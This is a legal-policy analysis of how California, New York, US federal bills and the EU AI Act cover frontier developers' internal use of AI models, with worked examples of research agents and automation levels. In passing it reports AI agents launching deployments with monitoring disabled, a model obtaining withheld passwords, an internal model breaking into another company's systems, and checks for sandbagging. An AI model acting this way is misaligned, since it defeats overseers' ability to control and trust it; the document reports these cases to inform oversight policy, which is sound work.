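The reach of the whole bill depends partly on the verb "used" in its definition of a foundation model. A frontier model is a type of foundation model, which the bill defines as one "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. If the definition said only "made available", a developer could argue that a model it kept in-house was not a frontier model at all. The word "used" makes that argument difficult for a company whose staff in two states work with the model.

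One less carefully drafted clause refers to "internally deployed models", although the bill defines a model as deployed only when a third party has access to it. A court would probably give the phrase its everyday meaning, and the wording matters little because "internal use" appears next to it.

A larger problem is that the clause on deciding "whether to internally utilize" a model doesn't clearly require a new decision when the in-house use changes. The decision concerns the model and not a particular task, so a developer could approve a model that was only going to answer staff questions (use A) and later let agents start training runs with it (use E). The bill does require developers to report on substantial modifications, but it defines these as significant changes in how a model "is deployed", which again means access by outsiders, so new permissions for in-house agents would not qualify.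 If the Department of Commerce learned of the change, it could order an extra assessment for the largest developers to monitor significant changes in risk.

The bill's strongest provision on in-house AI is the power to issue emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary may suspend or restrict that activity. The order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, and can depend on whether certain safeguards are present. The secretary could therefore stop research agents from launching training runs without restricting the staff assistant. No other American text discussed here lets the government make that distinction.

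The bill also sets a lower bar for reporting incidents than SB 53 does. Loss of control over a frontier model must be reported within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt. Since in-house failures may do no physical harm, this change could bring more of them to a regulator's attention than any change to the definition of "deploy" would.

### "Own use" in the EU AI Act

No provision of the EU's AI Act mentions internal use as plainly as SB 53 does. Whether the act covers in-house AI depends on Article 2, which applies it to providers that place an AI system on the Union market or put one into service there. For general-purpose AI models, the article mentions only placing them on the market.

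Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo argues that an in-house system can meet each part of this definition. The act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product rules use the word to mean making something available. The intended purpose is whatever the provider intends, and the act's definition of an AI system doesn't limit who may give it input or use its output. If a Californian developer gave engineers in a Paris office access to its research agents, it would be putting a system into service for its own use. This is Pistillo's strongest argument, because "own use" is hard to read as anything other than the provider's use of its own system.

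The words "in the Union" are less clear, and Pistillo leaves their meaning open. A developer might keep its agents, and everyone who works with them, in California. Another provision of Article 2 could still reach that developer, because it covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs research agents abroad and shares their findings with European staff, who then use them. Read literally, the provision could bring a whole research operation under EU law because of one emailed chart, though a court might well require a closer connection.

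A system covered by the act doesn't necessarily carry many duties. The act reserves its heaviest duties for systems in high-risk categories, which include software that screens job applicants but not agents that do AI research. An in-house hiring tool could therefore carry more duties than the agents in use E. The rules on catastrophic harm are mostly in the part of the act on general-purpose models, so for frontier developers, whether the act covers the model matters more than whether it covers the system built on it.

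### How Recital 97 may bring in the model

A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Most people would take this to mean offering the model to others. Pistillo considers a wider reading that would include a company's use of a model in its own business. He supports it with a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, which treats goods for use in a trader's own business as part of commercial activity. He admits that the wider reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market". It would also leave hardly any difference between that term and "putting into service", and legislators rarely use two terms for the same thing.

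He finds an argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its provisions.

1. A developer builds its own general-purpose model into an in-house system, by giving it tools, data and permissions.
2. The developer puts that system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market, so the duties on general-purpose models apply as well as those on systems.

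Most serious in-house work involves the kind of integration in step 1, since weights alone can't read a codebase or start an experiment. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind, the agent improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models it runs on. Google also sells Gemini models, so the example illustrates integration but doesn't show how the act would treat a model that stayed in-house. On this argument, weights that researchers only stored would remain outside the act until the developer released them or built them into a system in service.

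Pistillo adds that if the act excluded in-house general-purpose models, it would still apply to in-house systems built on narrow models, which are usually less capable, but miss the systems most likely to cause severe harm. This strange result is a reason for a court to prefer the wider reading if the text allows it. But as Pistillo acknowledges in a note, other commentators describe the duties on models as a "light" version of those on systems, so some difference in coverage may be deliberate.

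The main textual objection is that Article 2 has two verbs for systems and only one for models. If the legislators had wanted the in-house use of a model to be enough, they could have written "putting into service" for models too. Pistillo suggests that they may have seen no need, because Recital 97 already treats an integrated model as placed on the market. That is possible, but it relies on a recital for something an article would normally establish. EU courts use recitals to interpret provisions but don't let them override provisions, so the argument holds only if Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without extending it.

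The act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this exemption as not covering research aimed at products. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before release or in-house service, so it ends at about the time staff start to rely on the system.

### The exception for "purely internal processes"

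A limit in Recital 97 could undo much of this argument. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because it comes from the same recital as the rule he relies on, and a regulator could hardly apply one and ignore the other.

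The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the same limit. Pistillo cites them as listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives a fuller version of the example, in which the internal processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties or must affect the rights of natural persons in the EU. With these conditions included, the guidelines support covering some in-house uses and imply that others are exempt.

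The staff assistant in use A is probably exempt, because a company can sell AI models without a chatbot that explains its travel policy, and the chatbot's answers rarely affect anyone's rights. Agents that find a cheaper way to train the company's next commercial model are more likely to be covered, but the developer could argue that they were convenient, not essential, because human researchers would have found the method eventually. That argument becomes harder to defend as companies describe AI as central to their work. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

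Whether a use is "essential" still doesn't depend on what the agents are allowed to do. A coding agent that needs human approval for every change, as in use C, could be essential to a product. The agents in use E might start training runs without anyone's approval but work only on exploratory models that the company never sells. On a literal reading, the exemption could then exclude the riskier use, but not the safer one, from the rules on models, unless the agents' work affected someone's rights.

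Whether the act covers internal deployment has become a more urgent question since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In May, Pistillo still called the question open, although he also argued that Article 2 sets a "clear-cut rule" in favour of coverage.

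That July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) starts from this incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, and argues that the act may cover models that a company never releases, so companies cannot assume that what stays in-house is out of scope. The text of the act supports this cautious conclusion, but it doesn't follow that the act covers every such model.

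The following month, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also in Lawfare, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. The incident also makes the phrase "purely internal processes" harder to apply. OpenAI may have meant the model's work to stay inside the company, but the effects reached another company's computers. If the exemption depends on what the company intended, the process was internal until something went wrong, but if it depends on the effects, a developer can't know in advance whether it applies.

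### "Use" in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, avoids part of this difficulty by defining "use" broadly. Pistillo quotes its glossary, where "use" of a model means "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". The definition has no third-party condition and no limit on purpose, so all five example uses count.

Signatories may go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Their report on a model must describe how they have used it and expect to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They must also describe the versions they use themselves and how safeguards differ between versions. A regulator could learn from this that an in-house version lacks a filter that customers' versions have.

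The code's breadth helps only if the act covers the model. If a developer later sells a model in the EU, the duties apply throughout the model's life, including the months before release. Whether they apply to a model that never leaves the company depends on the Recital 97 argument. Kwon and Casper note that developers must submit the detailed report when they place a model on the market, and that the main document for purely internal systems is a more general safety framework. A regulator might therefore know a company's policy on research agents without knowing that the company was running any.

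### The verbs applied to uses A to E

The table covers uses of an unreleased frontier model by a hypothetical large frontier developer with staff in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It treats each use as if it were the model's only use, and the bills as if they were law.

| Text and wording | A: staff assistant | B: code completion | C: coding agent | D: agents that run experiments | E: agents that choose the research |
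|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, "internal use" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, "deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 315, "deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 315, "internal use" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S. 2938, "deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "deploy" | No | No | No | No | No |
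| FRONTIER Act, "internally utilize" and "internal use" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, system put into service for "own use" | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| EU AI Act, model covered through Recital 97 | Probably not | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Probably, if the work is essential to a product | Probably, if the work is essential to a product |
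| Code of Practice, "use", if the act covers the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the Recital 97 row has different answers, and the difference comes from the exemption for internal processes. The verbs describe a relation between a company and a model, which is the same whether an employee asks about train fares or agents spend a week testing training methods. "Operate" and "run" don't distinguish these cases either.

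In practice, a developer's uses also share models. If using a model for the research agents brings it under the EU's rules through Recital 97, the duties attach to the model, which remains covered even if it also runs the staff assistant.

When the agents in use E call another model on their own, it is less obvious that the developer is using that model. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by referring to "the internal use of its frontier models" without naming a user. Under the EU definition, who counts as the deployer depends on whose authority the use falls under, and that would still be the company's.

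There is a reasonable case for keeping the verb broad. Under SB 53 the regular summaries concern assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to list every email that its staff assistant redrafts. This removes much of the worry that a trigger as wide as "internal use" would send a regulator too many trivial entries. The drawback is that the developer decides which uses to describe in detail. It could assess its internal use as a whole and describe the research agents in a single sentence, and the term "internal use" alone would not establish that more detail was required.

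For the law itself to distinguish among in-house uses, a drafter has to add words after the verb. For example, the Code of Practice requires signatories to report use in the development of models, which covers uses D and E and much of B and C. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could prohibit a model from starting training runs without a person's approval. This would not affect the staff assistant, which has no permission to start training runs.

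## When testing becomes use, and what "extensively" could mean

The California and New York laws qualify the word "use" in one place, which covers the review of safeguards that is part of a large developer's decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The word "extensively" presumably means that a developer doesn't have to hold a review whenever a few people try out an unfinished model. But neither law defines the word, and because internal use can grow gradually, it may be hard to say when it became extensive.

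### Why an in-house model may have no launch date

A public release has a date partly because customers need a version that stays the same for a while. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer has no such reason to keep an in-house model stable. It can train the model further on its own code every few days, connect it to other AI systems, and give different teams variants that then develop separately. Staff may go from experimenting with the model to depending on it without any event that clearly counts as deployment.

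The coding agent in use C might move from testing to use through a series of sensible steps, none of which looks like a launch. In the first week, engineers give the agent old bugs that they have already fixed, compare its answers with their own and throw the answers away. Then someone gives it a new bug, likes the result and merges it into the shared code. Because the agent's tests run slowly on a laptop, the team lets it use the company's servers. A month later, nobody maintains the script that used to do the same job.

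Some work is both testing and use. If the agent fixes a fault in the training software, the company benefits from the fix and also gets a record of the session, which shows how capable the agent is and may help to improve it. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to struggle with such cases and see drawbacks in drawing the line too narrowly or too broadly. A model could stay in testing for years if a law exempted everything its developer called testing. But if one useful result ended the testing stage, evaluators might avoid realistic tasks, which probably reveal the most.

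A drafter could classify an activity as testing if people throw away the output and as use if they keep it. An inspector could check this for software, because merging code leaves a record. The rule works badly for agents that act during a trial, since an agent with real passwords can do damage even if nobody keeps the results. SB 53 covers risks from development as well as use, so the line between testing and use mainly affects when the review has to happen.

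### What the laws leave to the developer

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), "extensively" limits only this review. The provisions on managing catastrophic risk from "internal use" and on sending regular summaries to the state don't contain the word, so they apply to light use too. A court would probably conclude from this contrast that "extensively" must exclude some internal use.

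The law firm Davis Polk omits "extensively" from its summary of SB 53, which describes a review as part of any decision to use a model, "even internally". A developer that followed this summary would hold a review before any employee used the model, which is safe but probably more than the law requires. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) paraphrases the law's wording as using a model "extensively within the company", which doesn't clarify what "extensively" means.

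The word "decision" causes a separate difficulty, because the review is part of deciding to use a model extensively. If access spreads through fifty small approvals, perhaps nobody ever makes that decision. A court might treat the failure to stop the spread as a decision, especially once thousands of staff use the model, but a regulator couldn't rely on that ruling.

Because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the review, the developer can define "extensively" in its framework and is then legally bound by that definition. This gives developers a reason to be vague, since specifying a number commits them to more than leaving it out. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the review. A regulator could use those words to object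 to a framework that only repeated the statute. The bill that passed the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly has the same phrase about extensive use.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the duty to send summaries but gives no test for "extensively". The California Department of Technology invites public comment on the law through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* form, which lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not internal use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and instead had the department advise them through annual recommendations.

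New York's regulator has more power because the RAISE Act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act, and one of those rules could define "extensively". The office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Early choices may last, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's first decisions, including how detailed the frameworks should be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

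Delaney and colleagues quote passages about in-house risk from three developers' frameworks. Google DeepMind's refers to "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control, Anthropic's refers to "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and OpenAI's calls for safeguards that withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders. These passages concern how much damage a model or a person could do. A developer that read "extensively" in a similar way would look at the stakes of a use more than its size. That reading fits the purpose of the law, but the word normally refers to amount.

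Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before staff got access, and the review didn't depend on the extent of use. It included checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

### Tests of function and mechanical limits

A legislator or regulator could define "extensively" by the number of users, the duration of use, or the amount of computing used to run the model. A developer can easily count users from login records, and duration is just as easy to measure once the law specifies when the period begins. The amount of computing reflects how much work the model does, so five engineers whose agents run all night could count for more than five hundred people who redraft emails.

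Reliance means people act on the model's output without redoing or fully checking it. It has no obvious starting date, but a company could look for signs, such as how long reviewers spend on the agent's changes or what work would stop if the model were unavailable for a day. Access to sensitive systems, such as the training software or the store of model weights, is easier to date because somebody has to grant it.

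Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could attach duties to what a system does instead of trying to sharpen the line between testing and use. The duties would depend on whether the organisation relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. These functional criteria fit the risk well, but they depend on the developer's own reports, which a regulator cannot easily verify.

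A mechanical limit is a number that an outsider can check, such as a cap on the total computing used to run a model before the developer has met its legal duties. Kwon and Casper think this would be harder to game. It would also restrict how much a company could run a valuable model before the required security was in place. But the amount of computing may not reflect the risk, so the cap could cover harmless use and miss dangerous use.

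The trade-off is real, but some tests do better on both counts than others. Testing for access to sensitive systems is a test of function, and such access often leaves records, while reliance depends on habits and opinions. A computing cap can be gamed to some extent. If it applied to each model separately, a developer could split its work among four variants and get four allowances. The cap would also loosen as models became more efficient, because the same amount of computing would do more work.

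The two kinds of test also fit the existing phrase differently. A model that twenty people use to change the training software has sensitive access, but few readers would call its use extensive. New York's office might struggle to cover such a case just by interpreting "extensively", so a legislature that wanted to cover it should probably add a separate phrase.

### An eight-week example

Suppose a developer gives 20 evaluators access to a new model at the start of week 1, 200 engineers at the start of week 3, and 2,000 staff at the start of week 5, then releases the model to the public at the start of week 8.

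The evaluators only test the model. The engineers use it as a coding agent, as in use C, and give it access to the private training software on their first day. Most of the 2,000 staff use it as the assistant in use A. Each evaluator uses 10 units of computing a day, because automated testing takes a lot of computing, and each engineer uses 1 unit. The evaluators continue testing after the engineers join, and everyone works seven days a week.

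The limits in the table are invented for the example.

| Test | Limit | When use becomes extensive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 people | Week 3 |
| Number of users | 1,000 people | Week 5 |
| Duration | 30 days from first access | Week 5 |
| Duration | 30 days from first real work | Week 7 |
| Computing | 2,500 units in total | Week 2 |
| Computing | 5,000 units in total | Week 3 |
| Reliance | Engineers approve most changes without reading them closely | Perhaps weeks 4 to 7 |
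| Access to sensitive systems | The model can change training software | Week 3 |

Twenty evaluators use 200 units of computing a day, so they pass a total of 2,500 units on day 13, before anyone has done any real work with the model. From week 3, the evaluators and engineers together use 400 units a day, and the total passes 5,000 on day 20.

Every test applies before the public release, but it matters when and why each one applies. A review in week 3 could still change what the engineers' agent may do, but by week 7 the agent would have had access to the training software for four weeks. The limit of 1,000 users applies only because many people have started asking about the travel policy. Neither limit on users would ever have applied if only a small research team had the model.

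Kwon and Casper present tests of function and mechanical limits as alternatives, but a rule could combine them and require a review at whichever point came first, such as before the model gets access to sensitive systems or before it has 100 users. In the example, both would happen in week 3, and a developer that delayed one would still need a review before reaching the other. A combined rule would cover some harmless cases. That is tolerable when the consequence is an in-house review, but would be a more serious objection if it were a ban or a long report.

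### When the regulator finds out

The regulator may not hear about a model early even if the company reviews it early, because the review is internal and the state normally gets a summary of in-house risks only every three months.

If the developer sent its last summary just before week 1, the next would be due around the start of week 14. By then, the model would have been on sale for six weeks. The developer would have to publish its transparency report by week 8, so the public could read about the model's catastrophic risks before the state received a summary of the risks from using it in-house.

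The engineers first get access five weeks before the public release, and a summary is due every thirteen weeks. If release dates are unrelated to the reporting schedule, the chance that a deadline falls within those five weeks is 5 in 13, or about 38%. The other 62% of the time, the first summary due after real work began would arrive after the release. A developer that wanted to avoid an early summary could also choose its dates. In California it can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the regulator has to agree.

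The summaries keep the state informed over the years without requiring a developer to wait for permission. For a model that the developer never releases, they may be the state's only regular source of information. But they give little warning about a model that goes from first access to public sale in seven weeks.

### The IAPS decision tree

Delaney and colleagues' paper for IAPS proposes a faster procedure based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument should cover means (whether the model or an insider can cause serious harm), motive (whether either is inclined to) and opportunity (whether the controls would let them). A developer then works through three questions.

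1. Is the system riskier than any that the developer has released? It is if it's more capable, has fewer safety and oversight features, or has gone through a new kind of training that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the developer need only do what the law already requires.
2. Is the earlier safety case still valid? It isn't if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report, and a serious unforeseen incident should also prompt a new case. The developer then has 14 days to report. If only part of the argument has failed, the report can concentrate on that part. A developer with no earlier safety case has to write one.
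3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a new one, which can largely repeat the last if little has changed.

This procedure does not depend on the word "extensively", but somebody still has to decide when internal deployment begins, because Delaney and colleagues tie the report to that time. In the eight-week example, the new model is presumably more capable than anything the developer has released, and it has no safety case yet. If the 14 days ran from the evaluators' first access, the report would be due at the start of week 3, just as the engineers got access. If they ran from the engineers' first access, it would be due at the start of week 5. The choice would shift the report by only two weeks, and the regulator would have it before release either way.

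The first question becomes a weakness once the model goes on sale, because the comparison is with the riskiest system the developer has released, and from week 8 that may be this model. An in-house copy with the same abilities and filters would no longer be riskier on those grounds. Delaney and colleagues mention "expanded access" when they define internal use, but the list of things that make a system riskier does not include wider permissions. If a developer let agents running on the released model start training runs without approval, as in use E, it could argue that the procedure ended at the first question.

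A regulator could reply that removing human approval leaves the system with fewer oversight features. That is a good reply, but adding permissions to the list would be simpler. Delaney and colleagues also treat adding a single tool as a minor change that does not by itself bring a system into scope. Most tools are minor, but one that launches experiments could turn the coding agent in use C into a research agent like those in use D. If the model is unreleased and already riskier than the public ones, the second question covers this change, because the new tool gives the model more opportunity to do harm.

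### How small changes add up

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January and then changes throughout February, with daily training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be very different, but the developer may have had no duty to disclose this if its own criteria classed each change as immaterial.

The wording of SB 53 leaves a larger gap than the example suggests. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to require disclosure. But that disclosure is the public transparency report, which isn't due while a model stays in-house, so even a change the developer considered large would not trigger one. The annual review doesn't close the gap, because it concerns the framework and not the model. New York's text has the same structure.

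The EU's Code of Practice goes further for the models it covers. Kwon and Casper explain that companies must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. The code lists access to more tools and greater use of computing as possible causes of such a change. The duty begins when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. The company makes that judgement itself, so it could still judge each change in a long series to be immaterial.

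Whether a change counts as material depends on which earlier version the developer compares the system with. Suppose the developer retrains its coding agent every week, each round raises the agent's score on a set of engineering tasks by 3%, and under its rules a gain of 10% is material. If it compares each version with the one from the week before, no change is ever material, even though the score rises by about 43% over twelve weeks. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, the gain passes 10% in the fourth week.

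Delaney and colleagues use this better comparison, because their second question concerns changes since the previous report. They keep the quarterly report as a backstop because minor changes can together make a system notably riskier. If a team has made several variants of a model, each needs comparing with the version the developer assessed. Delaney and colleagues let a developer report only on the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why the argument extends to the others.

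Permissions are harder to add up than test scores. Permission to read a store of passwords and permission to send files outside the company might each seem acceptable, perhaps because different managers approved them months apart. An agent with both could send the passwords to an outsider. No percentage would show this, so a reviewer has to check all of the agent's permissions, including those that haven't changed recently. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems. A reviewer in March could use them to work out what the system was allowed to do in January and judge all the changes since then together.

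## Telling a staff assistant from a research agent: autonomy and permissions

An inspector reviewing a year of changes to an in-house system needs to know which of them brought it under the law. The model's name won't help, because an engineer might have the same model explaining the travel policy in one window and running experiments in another.

The step from staff assistant to research agent can look small. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, from 2023 to 2025, the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Coding agents then began to edit the files themselves. When staff copied the code, they also decided whether it was worth using, so the change removed a check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement among observers over whether such tools are the start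 of a self-improvement loop or ordinary software inside work that people direct.

### Attaching the duty to the model, the system or the use

Attaching a duty to the model is simplest, because a company has fewer models than tools and can list them. But the same duty then applies to a staff assistant and a research agent that run on the same model, and the developer can't reduce it by narrowing what the research agent may do. Agents that run on a model below the 10^26 threshold may also fall outside the duty.

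A duty attached to the system can treat the two windows differently, because their tools and permissions differ. Jackson also focuses on the system in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* when she asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The approach fails if the company merges the two windows into one tool that answers some requests and launches experiments for others. That tool is a single system, so the same duty applies to a question about train fares and a week of experiments.

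Attaching the duty to the use solves that problem, because the duty then covers the experiments but not the train fares, whichever tool handles them. But a use exists only once it has begun, so the law would not cover an agent that could start a training run but never has. A duty to put safeguards in place beforehand would therefore take effect too late. The developer would also have to classify thousands of sessions a day as research or not.

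A drafter can avoid most of these difficulties by tying the duty to the developer's decision to let a system do certain things in AI research. That decision comes before the work starts and usually leaves a record. The law has to specify which decisions count. Researchers have proposed two measures that could help, one for how much of a task the AI system does without a person and one for what the company lets it access or change.

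### The automation levels AL0 to AL5

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho set out a scale for the autonomy of AI in research. They wrote it to help forecasters judge how close AI is to doing AI research, which forecasters have had to infer from indirect signs such as the growth of computing power. They modelled it on O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose, since one of its tasks for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

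Epoch AI numbers its ratings from 0 to 5. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues call them automation levels (AL0 to AL5) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

- **AL0:** People do the task without AI, or AI adds nothing.
- **AL1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up or polishing a write-up. It doesn't change how people do the work or who does it.
- **AL2:** AI assists. It makes parts of the task noticeably faster or better, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
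- **AL3:** AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
- **AL4:** AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **AL5:** AI is autonomous. It completes the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

The ratings apply to single tasks. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each has subcategories. Those under "run" cover watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. They split a task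 in two if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and they divided work more finely where it calls for judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

The three authors graded each task by estimating how far current AI systems automate it. They call this "quite subjective" and suggest that internal tests could improve on it. Surveys of researchers or records of how staff use AI could also provide evidence for each task. Epoch AI rates what AI does across the field, but a legal version would have to rate one developer's system, because that is what a regulator needs to know about.

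Neighbouring levels can be hard to separate even with good evidence. Suppose an agent watches a training run overnight, notices a fault and restarts the run from an earlier point, and an engineer reads its summary in the morning. This is AL4 if the engineer is supervising the agent, and AL5 if she only finds out what happened. Her job description may not show which applies, so a grader would want to know whether she could have intervened during the night and how often she has reversed the agent's decisions.

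The list has gaps that matter more to a legislator than to a forecaster. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it includes decisions about which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Some tasks may also become obsolete. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share results in other ways. If a law applied only after every task on the list had reached AL4, one obsolete task could keep it from ever applying. Pistillo and colleagues instead propose flagging any closed research loop, meaning a line of research in which AI leads every task. This works if the grader counts only the tasks that the line of research involves.

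### Other scales, with other meanings of level 4

A statute that refers to "level 4" would need to define it, because researchers use competing scales. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, grades its developers' work from L1 to L5. At L3, AI manages routine work but a person must approve consequential decisions. At L4, it plans and carries out work independently within objectives people define, and at L5 it also identifies the objectives.

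The coding agent in use C could therefore be at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale and at level 3 on the *ZGCM-1* scale. It may complete a large assignment from a brief request, which is enough for AL4, but a person must approve the result before it enters the shared code, which sounds like L3. The research agents fit the *ZGCM-1* scale better. They are at L4 in use D, where people set the goal, and at L5 in use E, where the agents set it themselves.

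*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels, 0 to 5, for science in general. A level 4 system forms and tests its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined. A level 5 system can identify important problems for itself. This is close to the distinction in *ZGCM-1*, so two of the three scales place the top boundary where AI takes over choosing goals from people. Epoch AI places it where human involvement more or less ends. An agent that picked its own goals but needed human approval for each experiment would be at or near the top of the other two scales and probably at AL4 on Epoch AI's.

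All three scales are better suited to rating individual tasks than whole companies. The developers of the ZGCM-1 model rated experimentation and deployment at L4, but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at L2. They conclude that a single level for the whole workflow would be misleading. A legal definition that assigned one level to all of a developer's research would be misleading for the same reason.

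### What a system may read, change and run

Stix and colleagues cluster the permissions of in-house systems into three kinds, which resemble the settings on a computer file.

- Access, or read, permission lets a system draw on resources and information. A system that reviews a company's code, for example, could see its secret algorithms and also how its safety monitoring works.
- Write permission lets a system make new things available, such as code that will train later models.
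- Execute permission lets a system act. It might add its own code to the company's shared store, change a dataset, or direct other AI agents. Stix and colleagues also mention robots, and people who take instructions from the system.

They call this grouping "conceptually imprecise", and a court would agree. They list computing power under access, although an agent that uses a thousand chips for a week is doing more than reading. The write and execute permissions also overlap. If a company's servers run every script in a certain folder at midnight, an agent that is allowed to write to that folder can run any script.

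A drafter could deal with this by naming the objects a permission covers and the effects it allows. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about permissions over a system's own hardware, weights, architecture, training or oversight, or those of its successors. A rule about systems that can "cause a change to" any of these would cover the midnight script. Read access is the hardest permission to classify. An assistant needs to read a lot to be useful, and a rule that treated all reading of company code as sensitive would cover ordinary code completion. But an agent that has read how the monitoring works can more easily avoid it.

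### Computing power that an agent may spend without approval

Among permissions, Pistillo and colleagues consider it especially important to measure how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. AI progress depends heavily on experiments, which need computing power. With more of it, an agent can run more and larger experiments and start more helper agents. Legislators can also set a numerical limit on it.

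The limit has to apply to the combined use of agents that work together. Suppose a company lets each agent use 1,000 chip-hours a day without asking, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Fifty coordinated agents could then use 50,000 chip-hours a day, which is about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. Pistillo and colleagues count the permissions of "groups able to coordinate" as well as those of single agents.

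The same figures show why a legislator shouldn't use the frontier threshold for this purpose. The fifty agents would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, even if they used all their computing power to train one model. Research consists mostly of much smaller runs, and a rule about "training runs" needs its own minimum size. Without a minimum, it would cover an agent that spent ten minutes adjusting a tiny model on a single chip.

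A system's permissions show what it can do only to the extent that controls enforce them. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, Pistillo and colleagues report, and early versions of Claude Mythos Preview obtained passwords that Anthropic had withheld from them. If the law counted only what a company had formally allowed, such agents would seem to have narrow permissions. The definition should therefore include actions that a system can perform because the developer has not effectively blocked them. A developer can't know about every security flaw, so it would be fair to count only the actions that it knew were possible or could have discovered by testing.

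### How autonomy bears on oversight

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies a research agent's "autonomy level" as one factor that determines how much oversight it requires, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues equate this level with Epoch AI's ratings.

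The RAND account treats autonomy as one determinant of how much oversight an agent needs, which leaves room for others. Oversight can vary by degrees, so an agent at AL3 might need some checks and one at AL4 more, whereas a legal trigger is either met or not. The account therefore fits a law with graded duties better than one with a single threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same paper when they list things that agents might use without human approval, namely computing power for experiments, training runs and the tests that developers use to evaluate models.

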